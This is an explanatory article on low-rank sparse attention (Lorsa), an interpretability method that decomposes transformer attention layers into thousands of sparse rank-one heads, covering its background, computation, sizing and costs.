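# Low-rank sparse attention as a replacement for multi-head attention

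## Why attention heads are hard to interpret

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) is a method for breaking down the attention layers of a trained language model, which carry information from earlier words of a text to later ones. An ordinary attention layer has a dozen or a few dozen components called heads, and most of them are hard to describe briefly. Lorsa replaces these with thousands of much smaller heads, trained to produce the same output, in the hope that a person can say what each small head does. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Lorsa is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained network from its weights and activations. It is unrelated to the methods usually called "sparse attention", which speed up models on long texts by skipping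 most pairs of words, and it does not make models faster.

### What an attention layer computes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A transformer, the standard design, first turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts these scores into probabilities.

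The layers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An MLP layer works on each token's vector separately, so only attention layers move information from one token to another. Each attention layer has 12 heads in the small model Pythia-160M and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The heads run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream.

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$. A head uses three learned matrices to turn it into three shorter vectors: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. Roughly, the query encodes what token $i$ is looking for and the key encodes what a token has to offer. The head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key of every token up to and including $i$. A softmax then turns these scores into weights (real models first divide the scores by a constant):

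$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_l}}$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. Three tokens with scores of 2, 0 and 0 get weights of about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. The head uses these weights to average the values, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back to the width of the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices only ever act in pairs. Multiplying them out gives

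$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The first product is the query-key (QK) circuit, which decides which earlier tokens the head attends to. The second is the output-value (OV) circuit, which decides what the head copies from those tokens and where it writes it. One can study them apart. If a researcher records the attention patterns from one run and holds them fixed, the head's output becomes a linear function of the residual stream, and the only nonlinear step, the softmax, sits on the QK side.

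Both matrices have a rank no higher than the head's internal width, which is 64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. A single head can therefore carry up to 64 or 128 independent directions from one token to another, all under the same attention pattern.

### The induction head

The best-understood attention heads are induction heads. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" has just appeared again, the model should predict "Potter", and it does this using two heads in different layers.

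A head in the earlier layer attends from every token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at the first "Potter" then also contains the information that the previous token was "Harry". The induction head, in a later layer, builds its keys from this information and its queries from the current token. At the second "Harry", the query matches the key at "Potter", so the induction head attends there. Its OV circuit then copies "Potter", which raises that token's logit. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

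Elhage and colleagues worked this out in a two-layer model without MLP layers. They tested it on random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually follow others could not help, and the heads still attended to the right place. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended the idea to larger models and defined the heads as those that look back to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token and predict it again.

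Later work has found other kinds of induction heads. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words or concepts, and showed that switching off the token-level heads makes a model paraphrase text it would otherwise have copied verbatim. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches on rhyme. In one poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copies the line break. In all these cases, a reader can say what the QK circuit matches and what the OV circuit moves. Interpretability researchers would like such an account for every head.

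### Heads with several jobs

Attention heads mostly don't have a single, clear function, and successor heads help show why. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads in several model families that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", which looks like a clear function. They then tested the strongest such head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 randomly chosen passages of ordinary text. At each token, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the prediction with its average and checked whether the prediction got worse.

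The head mattered in four kinds of situation. It increments items in a sequence (succession), completes acronyms (after "Microsoft Test Manager (" it promotes "MT"), copies earlier tokens, and promotes items that come later in a sequence but not next. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the loss the head saved, and passages that fitted none of the four categories accounted for 28.7%. These behaviors can compete at the same position, since a phrase like "the First Limited Corporation" could be followed by "Second" or "FLC".

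Researchers call a component with several unrelated jobs polysemantic. In a head-by-head survey of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, researchers found only 14 that plausibly do one thing and estimated that over 90% do at least two. They looked at only a small sample of each head's behaviour, but they did describe many heads, listing several roles for most of them. He et al. therefore overstate the problem when they cite the survey as a failed attempt to interpret more than 90% of the heads.

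Luger and colleagues give the clearest recent example, another head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had studied it as a head that tracks the length of the current line, attending from one line break to the previous one. It also joins the two halves of a year, because the model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and it joins the pieces of long words such as "interpret" and "ability". Its queries, keys and outputs fall into three separate clusters, one for each task. This description is still incomplete, because the head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later years, a cutoff nobody could have predicted from the examples.

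Some heads are hard to interpret for a different reason. Earlier work found that one head in the same model selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but when Luger and colleagues looked at the text on which it was most active, they found no multiple-choice questions. They suspect that the head does one general job, fetching content that the model has already marked as relevant, but they could not describe that job precisely enough to test it.

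### Attention superposition

If individual heads do not correspond to individual jobs, they may be the wrong components to interpret. He et al. hypothesize that heads are made up of more basic attention units, each of which moves information between tokens in a single interpretable way. The attention superposition hypothesis is that one unit may be spread across several heads, while one head carries parts of several units.

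The idea comes from an older one about neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. Reading one feature then also picks up some of the features it overlaps with, which is called interference. Features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other, and a nonlinear step can suppress much of the interference that remains.

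Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal research notes, proposed that superposition also occurs across attention heads. Its experiment builds on a limitation that Elhage and colleagues had pointed out. If a head uses an earlier "keep" to promote "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", it must also promote "in bay" and "at mind", because the output of its OV circuit depends only on "keep" and not on the token that receives it. Anthropic trained one-layer toy models on data with more of these conflicting rules than heads, and the models encoded each rule across at least two heads. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a forum post that followed up the experiment, objected that the task divides naturally between two heads rather than into individual rules, so a model that uses both heads has not put anything in superposition.

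Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) reports a toy model whose units are known in advance. The researchers generated five "true" units, each with its own sparse attention pattern $A^u$ and a fixed, sparse OV matrix $W^u$. They filled the residual stream with random numbers, applied all five units, summed the results and passed the sum through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A student model with only two heads had to reproduce the output. It received the five patterns and learned two mixing weights per unit, one for each head. The same weights blended the five patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two.

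Call the two numbers for unit $u$ the vector $m_u$. Multiplying out the student's two heads gives, before the ReLU,

$$\sum_{u,w} (m_u \cdot m_w) \sum_j A^u_{ij}\, W^w x_j .$$

Ideally, the student's $m_u \cdot m_w$ would be 1 when $u$ and $w$ are the same unit and 0 otherwise. With two units, the student could achieve this by giving each its own head. But five vectors in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so one unit's pattern ends up moving some of the information that another unit's OV matrix reads. If five vectors of length one were spaced evenly around a circle, each would have a dot product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. Anthropic plotted the learned vectors and found that their arrangement strongly resembled the regular geometry of features in toy models of neurons.

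Sparse OV matrices were important for this result, and superposition usually did not appear with dense ones. Based on the algebra, this is probably because a sparse matrix introduces errors into only a few output coordinates, where the ReLU can often remove them, while a dense matrix introduces errors into every coordinate.

The set-up favors the hypothesis, though, because the student is given its patterns and may combine them linearly, whereas a real head has to produce one pattern from one QK circuit and a softmax. Luger and colleagues, whose team built the toy model, wrote in May 2026 that it was unclear whether such models capture anything that occurs in real heads.

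Polysemantic heads are not conclusive evidence of superposition either, although He and colleagues list them first among their evidence. A neuron writes to a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart, which is already superposition. But a head writes to many directions. Luger and colleagues point out that it can put each of its jobs in a separate direction, and later layers can read them from that head alone. The head that handles years, long words and line breaks may therefore contain three separate units, none of them spread over other heads. Evidence of superposition has to show several heads jointly doing one job.

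### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The first evidence of that kind came from a tool developed for neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Given a vector $x$, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b',$$

where $f$ has many more entries than $x$. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero, either with a penalty on their size or by keeping only the $K$ largest. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the matching entry of $f$ gives its strength. If the network did store sparse features in superposition, these directions ought to recover them one by one. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained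 SAEs on the outputs of attention layers in models of up to 2 billion parameters and found features that people could interpret.

An attention layer's output is a sum over heads and earlier tokens, so a feature's strength can be split into contributions from each head and token. He and colleagues note that several heads contribute together to some features, and they count this as naturally occurring superposition. This is better evidence of superposition than polysemantic heads are, but it depends on the SAE's features being real units of the model. That assumption calls for caution, because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Later tests have strengthened the case for superposition but not settled it, and as of May 2026 Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed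 example in a real language model.

An SAE on attention outputs is also limited because it only reconstructs the vector it takes in. It can show that the layer wrote "Potter" at the second "Harry", but it has no QK circuit of its own to explain why the layer attended where it did. For MLP layers, researchers overcame the equivalent problem with transcoders. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it takes the MLP layer's input and predicts its output, so it stands in for the layer's computation. Its input weights connect directly to what earlier layers wrote, and its output weights to what later layers read, which makes it much easier to trace causes through the model. Anthropic's January 2024 notes sketched a version for attention, in which a wide attention block is trained to predict the original layer's output with some pressure towards sparsity. The researchers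 had only just begun this work and did not yet know how best to apply that pressure.

Two groups reported on such a layer in April 2025. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, described Anthropic's attempt, the attention replacement layer. Researchers on the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University (He et al.) posted a preprint on Lorsa on 29 April and published a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

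## How a low-rank sparse attention layer computes its output

Like the attention layer it replaces, a Lorsa layer receives the residual stream at every token, after the normalisation step that precedes attention. Most of its computation is ordinary attention. The main differences are that each head carries a single number from token to token instead of a vector, and that only the $K$ strongest heads contribute to the output at each token.

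### The forward pass

Let $X$ be the input, a matrix with one row $x_i$ per token. The first steps are the same as in an original head. The queries $q_i = W_q x_i$ and keys $k_j = W_k x_j$ give scores, which are divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. A softmax then turns the scores into an attention pattern $A$.

An original head would now compute a value vector of 64 or 128 numbers for each token. A Lorsa head computes one number, the dot product of the token's vector with a learned vector $w_v$. It then averages these numbers using the attention weights:

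$$v_j = w_v \cdot x_j, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

For all tokens at once, this is $v = Xw_v$ and $z = Av$, where $z_i$ is the head's activation at token $i$. He and colleagues also add a learned constant to each value. Because the attention weights add up to one, this shifts $z_i$ by the same constant at every token.

The layer does this for all its heads, compares their activations at each token, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining head multiplies its activation by its own output direction $w_o$, and the layer adds up the results. If $S_i$ is the set of heads kept at token $i$, the output is

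$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \in S_i} z_i^h\, w_o^h .$$

Suppose a text has three tokens and a layer has three heads, with $K = 2$. At the third token, the heads might compute the following:

| Lorsa head | Attention weights | Values | Activation $z$ | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0, 3, 1 | 2.3 | yes |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 2, 0, 1 | 0.4 | no |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2, 0, 0.5 | 1.1 | yes |

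For head 1, the sum is 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.3, nearly all of it from the second token. This breakdown by token is called the z pattern, and it is one of the main tools for interpreting a head. The layer drops head 2 and outputs $2.3\,w_o^1 + 1.1\,w_o^3$. The directions $w_o^1$ and $w_o^3$ need not be perpendicular. For example, if they were $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the output would be $(2.96, 0.88)$.

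Heads 1 and 2 have the same attention weights because they share a QK circuit. Their values depend only on the tokens attended to, so a different query token changes the weights but not the values. If the shared weights at the second token were 0.9 and 0.1, head 1's activation would be 0.3 and head 2's would be 1.8. The set of active heads therefore varies from token to token.

### Keeping only K heads

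At each token, He and colleagues keep 64 of about 6,000 heads (roughly 1%) in Pythia-160M and 128 of about 32,000 (roughly 0.4%) in Llama-3.1-8B.

The top-K rule comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Earlier SAEs used a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, which also made the active ones too small. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives a simple example. If a single feature has a correct strength of 1 and the penalty has a weight of 1, training minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, where $f$ is the strength the SAE reports. The minimum is at $f = 1/2$, which is half the true strength.

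A top-K layer doesn't need the penalty, because the researcher sets the number of active components directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) found that top-K SAEs also reconstruct their input better than penalised ones at the same sparsity, and that the advantage grows with size. One drawback is that $K$ is the same for every token, so a token at which the original layer does very little gets as many heads as one at which it does a lot.

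Two further details make the activations easier to interpret. The first is a ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero. Attention weights are always positive, so an activation can be negative only if some of the values are. A head with a negative activation would write the opposite of its usual direction, and a reader would have to work out what both directions mean. The ReLU prevents this and otherwise changes almost nothing, because the $K$ largest activations among thousands are nearly always positive. Gao and colleagues found the same in their SAEs, where training curves with and without the ReLU were indistinguishable.

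The second detail is a rescaling. The output depends only on the product $z\,w_o$, so halving $w_v$ and doubling $w_o$ changes the size of $z$ but not the output. He and colleagues remove this ambiguity by multiplying $w_v$ and the added constant by the length of $w_o$, then dividing $w_o$ by its length. Every output direction then has length one, and $z$ is the length of the vector that the head writes.

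This matters for selecting heads as well as for readability. Suppose one head has $z = 3$ and an output vector of length 0.5, while another has $z = 0.5$ and an output vector of length 4. Ranking the heads by their raw activations would favour the first, although it writes a vector of length 1.5 and the second writes one of length 2. The same team's *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, deals with the problem by resetting every output direction to length one after each training batch.

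### Word order and shared keys

The attention scores above depend on what the tokens contain but not on where they are. Pythia and Llama add this information with rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the distance between the tokens matters:

$$(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j)$$

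where $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$. In practice, the model splits each vector into pairs of coordinates and rotates the pairs at different speeds. This lets a head prefer, say, the token immediately before the current one, whatever that token is.

A Lorsa layer applies the same rotations to its own queries and keys. *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, OpenMOSS's software documentation, strongly recommends copying the original model's rotation settings, because the wrong settings make it harder for the layer to learn the original attention patterns. If the original model normalises its queries and keys before taking their dot product, the software can do the same.

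Llama also uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. He et al. deliberately leave this out of Lorsa and report that doing so does not hurt performance. Heads within a QK group, by contrast, share queries and keys but have their own values.

### What "rank one" covers

The OV matrix of a Lorsa head is $W_{OV} = w_o w_v^\top$, which has rank one. The head always writes a multiple of $w_o$, and it copies only each token's dot product with $w_v$. He and colleagues chose this design because they assume that models represent each feature as a single direction in the residual stream. If so, a head that reads one direction and writes one direction should read only one or a few features and write only one or a few.

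"Low-rank" refers only to this half of the head. The QK circuit keeps the full width of an original head, so it can match many features at once. He and colleagues found that narrower QK circuits performed much worse, so they kept the wide ones and shared them between Lorsa heads to save parameters. Heads that share a QK circuit also share an attention pattern. A Pythia layer has about 6,000 heads and 96 patterns, or 64 heads per pattern, while a Llama layer has about 32,000 heads and 256 patterns, or 128 heads per pattern.

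On their research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe a training penalty intended to keep both the QK and OV circuits simple. It is based on the product of the two circuits' nuclear norms, which tend to be smaller for matrices of lower rank. If the original model contains several independent rules, such as promoting "mind" after "keep" and "in", the penalty encourages the replacement layer to give each rule its own head with rank-one QK and OV circuits.

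With a shared QK circuit, a group of Lorsa heads looks a lot like one original head. Without the selection and the ReLU, the group's total output would be

$$\sum_h w_o^h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \Big( \sum_h w_o^h w_v^{h\top} \Big) x_j .$$

The matrix in brackets has rank up to 64 in Pythia, the same as an original head's OV matrix. The layer would then be an ordinary attention layer with 96 heads instead of 12.

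Unlike an ordinary attention head, Lorsa selects each direction separately. In an ordinary head, you can mix the dimensions of the value vector with an invertible matrix and undo the mixing in $W_O$ without changing the output, so there is no reason to expect a single value dimension to mean anything. In Lorsa, mixing the dimensions would change which of them make it into the top $K$, and therefore change the output. Training can therefore favour particular directions. This doesn't guarantee that a person can interpret them, but He and colleagues found that heads in the same group often have related but distinct functions, so they treat them as separate heads instead of as dimensions of a larger one. In some groups, they found no clear relation between the heads.

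### Comparison with SAEs and transcoders

The outputs of Lorsa, an attention-output SAE and a transcoder all have the same form, a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The three differ in what they take in, what they predict and how they compute the strength of each direction:

| | Input | Target | Strength of a direction at token $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | the original heads' outputs $o_i$ at one token | the same vector | $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\text{enc}} \cdot o_i + b)$ |
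| Transcoder | the MLP layer's input $x_i$ at one token | the MLP layer's output | $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\text{enc}} \cdot x_i + b)$ |
| Lorsa | the attention layer's input at all tokens up to $i$ | the attention layer's output | $\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j)$, if among the $K$ largest |

The SAE starts from a vector to which the original layer has already moved information from other tokens. Kissane and colleagues join the outputs of all the heads into one long vector, before $W_O$ maps them back to the residual stream. (They call this vector $\mathbf{z}$, but it has nothing to do with Lorsa's activation $z$.) Written out by head and token, without the constant and the ReLU, a feature's strength is

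$$w_{\text{enc}} \cdot o_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(u^h \cdot x_j),$$

where $h$ runs over the original heads and $u^h$ is the direction that the feature reads through head $h$. In Pythia-160M, explaining one feature can therefore take 12 attention patterns and 12 directions. A Lorsa head has one of each. If several original heads produce a feature together, Lorsa has to find a single pattern that does the same job, or else split the job between several of its own heads.

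Lorsa is closer to a transcoder, since both predict a layer's output from its input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train a transcoder to minimize the squared difference between its output and the MLP layer's, plus a sparsity penalty. If every token attended only to itself, $A_{ii}$ would be 1 and $z_i$ would be $w_v \cdot x_i$ plus a constant. The Lorsa layer would then be a top-K transcoder, with $w_v$ as the encoder and $w_o$ as the decoder. Attention adds a step between encoding and decoding, in which the head averages the encoder's outputs over several tokens.

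### The QK circuit as a gate

He and colleagues compare Lorsa to a gated transcoder that reads from several tokens, with the QK circuit as the gate. The idea of a gate comes from Rajamanoharan and colleagues. In an ordinary SAE, the same number determines whether a feature is active and how strong it is. Their gated version computes the two separately:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}[\,g(x) > 0\,] \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(m(x))$$

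The first factor is the gate, which is either 0 or 1, and the second sets the strength. In a Lorsa head, each token's contribution $A_{ij} v_j$ is a similar product. The vector $w_v$ extracts the value $v_j$ from token $j$, and the QK circuit determines how much of it reaches token $i$. In the example, head 1 receives 70% of the second token's value and 20% of the third token's.

The comparison with a gated SAE shows that a Lorsa head is linear apart from its attention pattern and the final selection, but the comparison is loose. The gates of a gated SAE open and close independently, whereas attention weights add up to one, so a head that attends more to one token must attend less to others, and it can never give every token zero weight. If nothing in the text matches the head's query, its output is small only if the values at the tokens it attends to are small. Induction heads keep their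 output small in this way when they attend to the first token of the text.

The gates are also computed differently. In a gated SAE, every feature has its own gate, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues project the input onto the same direction to compute both the gate and the feature's strength. A Lorsa QK circuit has weights separate from $w_v$ and compares two tokens instead of using only one. All the heads in a group share this circuit, so the gate cannot determine which of them are active. In the example, heads 1 and 2 attend to the same tokens with the same weights, and the layer keeps only head 1 because its values at those tokens are larger.

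## Choosing the size of the layer and what it costs

Building a Lorsa layer requires choosing four sizes: the number of heads, the number $K$ of heads active at each token, the width of the QK circuits and the number of QK groups. The first two mainly affect how much of the original layer the replacement can capture and how much a person then has to read. The two QK sizes largely determine whether the layer fits on a GPU.

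| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 | 16 |
| Width of an original head | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | 6,144 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token ($K$) | 64 | 128 | 64 |

He and colleagues chose the sizes for Pythia and Llama. The sizes for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, come from a set of layers that OpenMOSS released in April 2026. They appear on the model's page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the components of open models.

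### The number of heads and K

All three models have eight Lorsa heads for every dimension of the residual stream. This multiple is called the expansion factor in OpenMOSS's software. An original Pythia layer has 12 heads with 64 value dimensions each, for a total of 768. The Lorsa layer has 6,144 heads with one value dimension each, so it has 512 times as many heads but only eight times as many value dimensions. He et al. describe their layers as having 500 to 1,000 times more heads than the originals, which is correct but makes the increase sound larger than it is.

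The factor of eight does not come from any theory. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, used the same number of heads in a later experiment on Llama and called the choice empirical. In layer 3 of Pythia-160M, He and colleagues measured how the training loss depends on the number of parameters and on $K$, and found a relation similar to the one Gao and colleagues found for SAEs. With a relation like this, the loss keeps falling smoothly as the layer grows, so the layer's size usually depends on the budget. Most of the heads in these layers never activate, so the useful size is smaller than the nominal size.

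Raising $K$ makes the reconstruction more accurate but gives the reader more to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the attention outputs of a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which are also what a Lorsa layer has to predict. Going from 40 to 80 active features lowered the normalised error from 0.337 to 0.273. The first ten extra features lowered it by 0.020 and the last ten by 0.012, so the improvement slowed but the error was still falling at 80.

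The work of reading the active heads grows in proportion to $K$. On a prompt of 20 tokens, the Lorsa layers for Pythia have about 15,000 active heads (20 tokens × 12 layers × 64 heads), and those for Llama have about 82,000. Each layer is still sparse compared with the original. At every token, a Lorsa layer for Llama passes on 128 numbers instead of the 4,096 that the 32 original heads pass on together.

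### Why the QK circuits have to be wide

He and colleagues would ideally have made the QK circuits one-dimensional too, so that each head compared tokens along a single direction. To find out how narrow the circuits could be, they trained layers for Pythia-160M with different QK widths, on contexts of 256 and 1,024 tokens. Every layer had four times as many parameters as the original attention layer, which gives 3,072 Lorsa heads.

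This fixed budget allows more QK circuits if each one is narrower. At a width of 64, every 64 heads have to share a circuit, so the layer has 48 attention patterns. A width of 16 would allow 192 patterns, and a width of 1 would give every head its own. Despite the extra patterns, performance fell as the circuits became narrower, and much more steeply below 64, the width of Pythia's original heads. He et al. concluded that the QK circuits must be at least as wide as an original head.

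Induction helps explain this result. An induction head has to find a token whose predecessor matches the current token, and it has to do so for thousands of different tokens. Suppose its QK circuit had rank one. The score between a current token $a$ and a candidate whose predecessor is $b$ would then be a product of two numbers:

$$\text{score}(a, b) = \alpha_a\, \beta_b .$$

The candidate with the largest $\beta_b$ scores highest for every $a$ with a positive $\alpha_a$, and the candidate with the smallest $\beta_b$ scores highest for every $a$ with a negative $\alpha_a$. If a text mentions Harry Potter, Sherlock Holmes and Hermione Granger, "Harry" and "Sherlock" can have different highest-scoring candidates, but "Hermione" must then have the same one as "Harry" or "Sherlock".

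Two-dimensional queries and keys can in principle match each token exactly, but the scores must be multiplied by a very large number. Suppose 1,000 tokens are spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, and each token's position is both its query and its key. Each token's dot product with itself is 1, the highest score, while its dot product with either neighbour is 0.99998. For the softmax to give the right token 100 times the weight of a neighbour, the model would have to multiply all the scores by more than 200,000. In 64 dimensions, the vectors can be much further apart. Among 1,000 random unit vectors, the closest to any given one typically has a dot product of about 0.4 with it, so multiplying the scores by 8 is enough.

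He et al. suggest that induction may explain their result. One of their Lorsa heads performs induction only for the word "you", so it needs just one output direction. Its QK circuit must still match many tokens, including "with", "thank" and "do", because these often come before "you". Simpler rules, such as promoting "mind" after "keep" and "in", need only a rank-one QK circuit, but a Lorsa layer gives both kinds of head the same QK width.

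Jermyn and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their QK diagonalization method, which tries to reproduce the attention patterns of original heads using pairs of learned features. Each pair has one feature read from the query and one from the key, and adds a rank-one term to the score. They struggled to bring the normalised error down to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active pairs well below the width of the head. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not reduce the error. They suspected the rank-one design rather than a flaw in their training, and switched to higher-rank features.

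Two groups using different methods found that narrow QK circuits do not work well. But both results depend on the circuits that training produced, and better training might produce narrower circuits that work. He et al. list narrower, independent circuits among the improvements they most want.

### Sharing the QK circuits

Wide QK circuits need many parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, one circuit consists of two 4,096 by 128 matrices, or about 1.05 million parameters, while the two OV vectors of a Lorsa head have only 8,192 in total. If each of the 32,768 heads had its own QK circuit, the circuits for a single layer would have 34 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the entire model.

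Jermyn and colleagues found it hard to scale their attention replacement layer to large numbers of heads efficiently. Their penalty on the rank of the circuits does not reduce the size of the matrices that the computer has to store. Lorsa saves parameters by design, with rank-one OV circuits and shared QK circuits. If $g$ heads share a QK circuit of width $d_{QK}$, in a model whose residual stream has width $d$, the number of parameters per head is

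$$2d + \frac{2d\, d_{QK}}{g} .$$

The first term is for the two OV vectors, and the second is the head's share of the QK circuit. He and colleagues set $g$ equal to $d_{QK}$, which gives $4d$. A head with its own QK circuit of width one would cost the same. For a Llama layer with 32,768 heads, different amounts of sharing lead to these totals:

| QK groups | Heads per group | QK parameters | OV parameters | Total |
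|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 34.4 billion | 268 million | 34.6 billion |
| 256 | 128 | 268 million | 268 million | 537 million |
| 32 | 1,024 | 34 million | 268 million | 302 million |

The 256 groups for Llama and 96 for Pythia are each eight times the original number of heads. He and colleagues also tested how far they could reduce the number of groups. Moderate sharing preserved performance, but performance dropped sharply once a layer had fewer groups than the original had heads. They therefore set a second limit of at least 12 groups for Pythia and 32 for Llama. The limit makes sense because an original Llama layer can attend in 32 different ways at each token, and a replacement with fewer patterns has to merge some of them.

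OpenMOSS recommends first setting the number of groups to the number of original heads times the expansion factor, then reducing it if the layer is too large. For the 16,384 heads of the Qwen release, this rule would give 128 groups and 134 million parameters per layer, while the minimum of 16 groups would give 76 million. The documentation's example for Qwen3-1.7B uses the minimum, with 65,536 heads, $K = 256$, and 4,096 heads sharing each attention pattern. Reducing the number of groups has a limited effect on the parameter count because the OV vectors stay the same size. In the Llama layer, going from 256 groups to 32 removes 44% of the parameters.

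Some sharing between heads suits the way attention works. Induction, for example, can use one pattern to copy many different words, but Lorsa needs a separate head for each direction it writes. There is little reason, though, to think that the groups of heads that share should all be the same size. Jermyn and colleagues studied multitoken transcoders, sparse models of attention in which each feature moves between tokens according to its own weighted mixture of the original heads' patterns. Many features had nearly identical mixtures, and the sizes of the resulting clusters followed a smooth power law, with many small clusters, a few large ones and no typical size. If Lorsa heads are similar, groups of exactly 64 or 128 will split some natural clusters and combine others, which will also make heads harder to interpret independently.

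A multitoken transcoder has no QK circuits of its own. Each feature stores one weight per original head instead of a share of two large matrices. But because it reuses the original attention patterns, it cannot explain why the model attends where it does.

### The size of a full set of layers

Replacing all 32 attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B with Lorsa layers takes about 17 billion parameters, roughly twice as many as the model has. At two bytes per parameter, the Lorsa layers occupy 34 GB and the model 16 GB. For Pythia-160M, the 12 Lorsa layers have 226 million parameters, about 1.4 times as many as the model.

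He et al. list 64M parameters for an original Llama attention layer and 512M for the Lorsa layer that replaces it, where M means $2^{20}$ (so 512M is about 537 million). The actual ratio is larger than this factor of eight, because their count for the original layer ignores grouped-query attention. Llama's 32 heads share eight sets of keys and values, so the original layer has only about 42 million parameters, and the Lorsa layer is nearly 13 times as large.

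### Computation and memory on longer texts

For each token, computing the queries, keys, values and output of a Lorsa layer takes about one multiplication per parameter, or 537 million in the Llama layer, regardless of the length of the text. The layer then has to compare the token with the others and move the values, which takes more computation as the text gets longer.

In a text of $n$ tokens, each of the 256 QK circuits compares the token's query with $n$ keys of width 128, which takes $256 \times 128 \times n = 32{,}768\,n$ multiplications. Each of the 32,768 heads then multiplies $n$ values by their attention weights, which takes another $32{,}768\,n$. At 1,024 tokens, the two steps add up to 67 million multiplications, an eighth of the number that the rest of the layer needs regardless of the text's length. The two numbers are equal at 8,192 tokens, twice the width of the residual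 stream. Code that skips the later tokens, which a head can't attend to, needs about half as many multiplications for these two steps.

Keeping only $K$ heads saves little computation, because the layer has to compute all 32,768 activations to find the 128 largest. The only saving is in the final output step.

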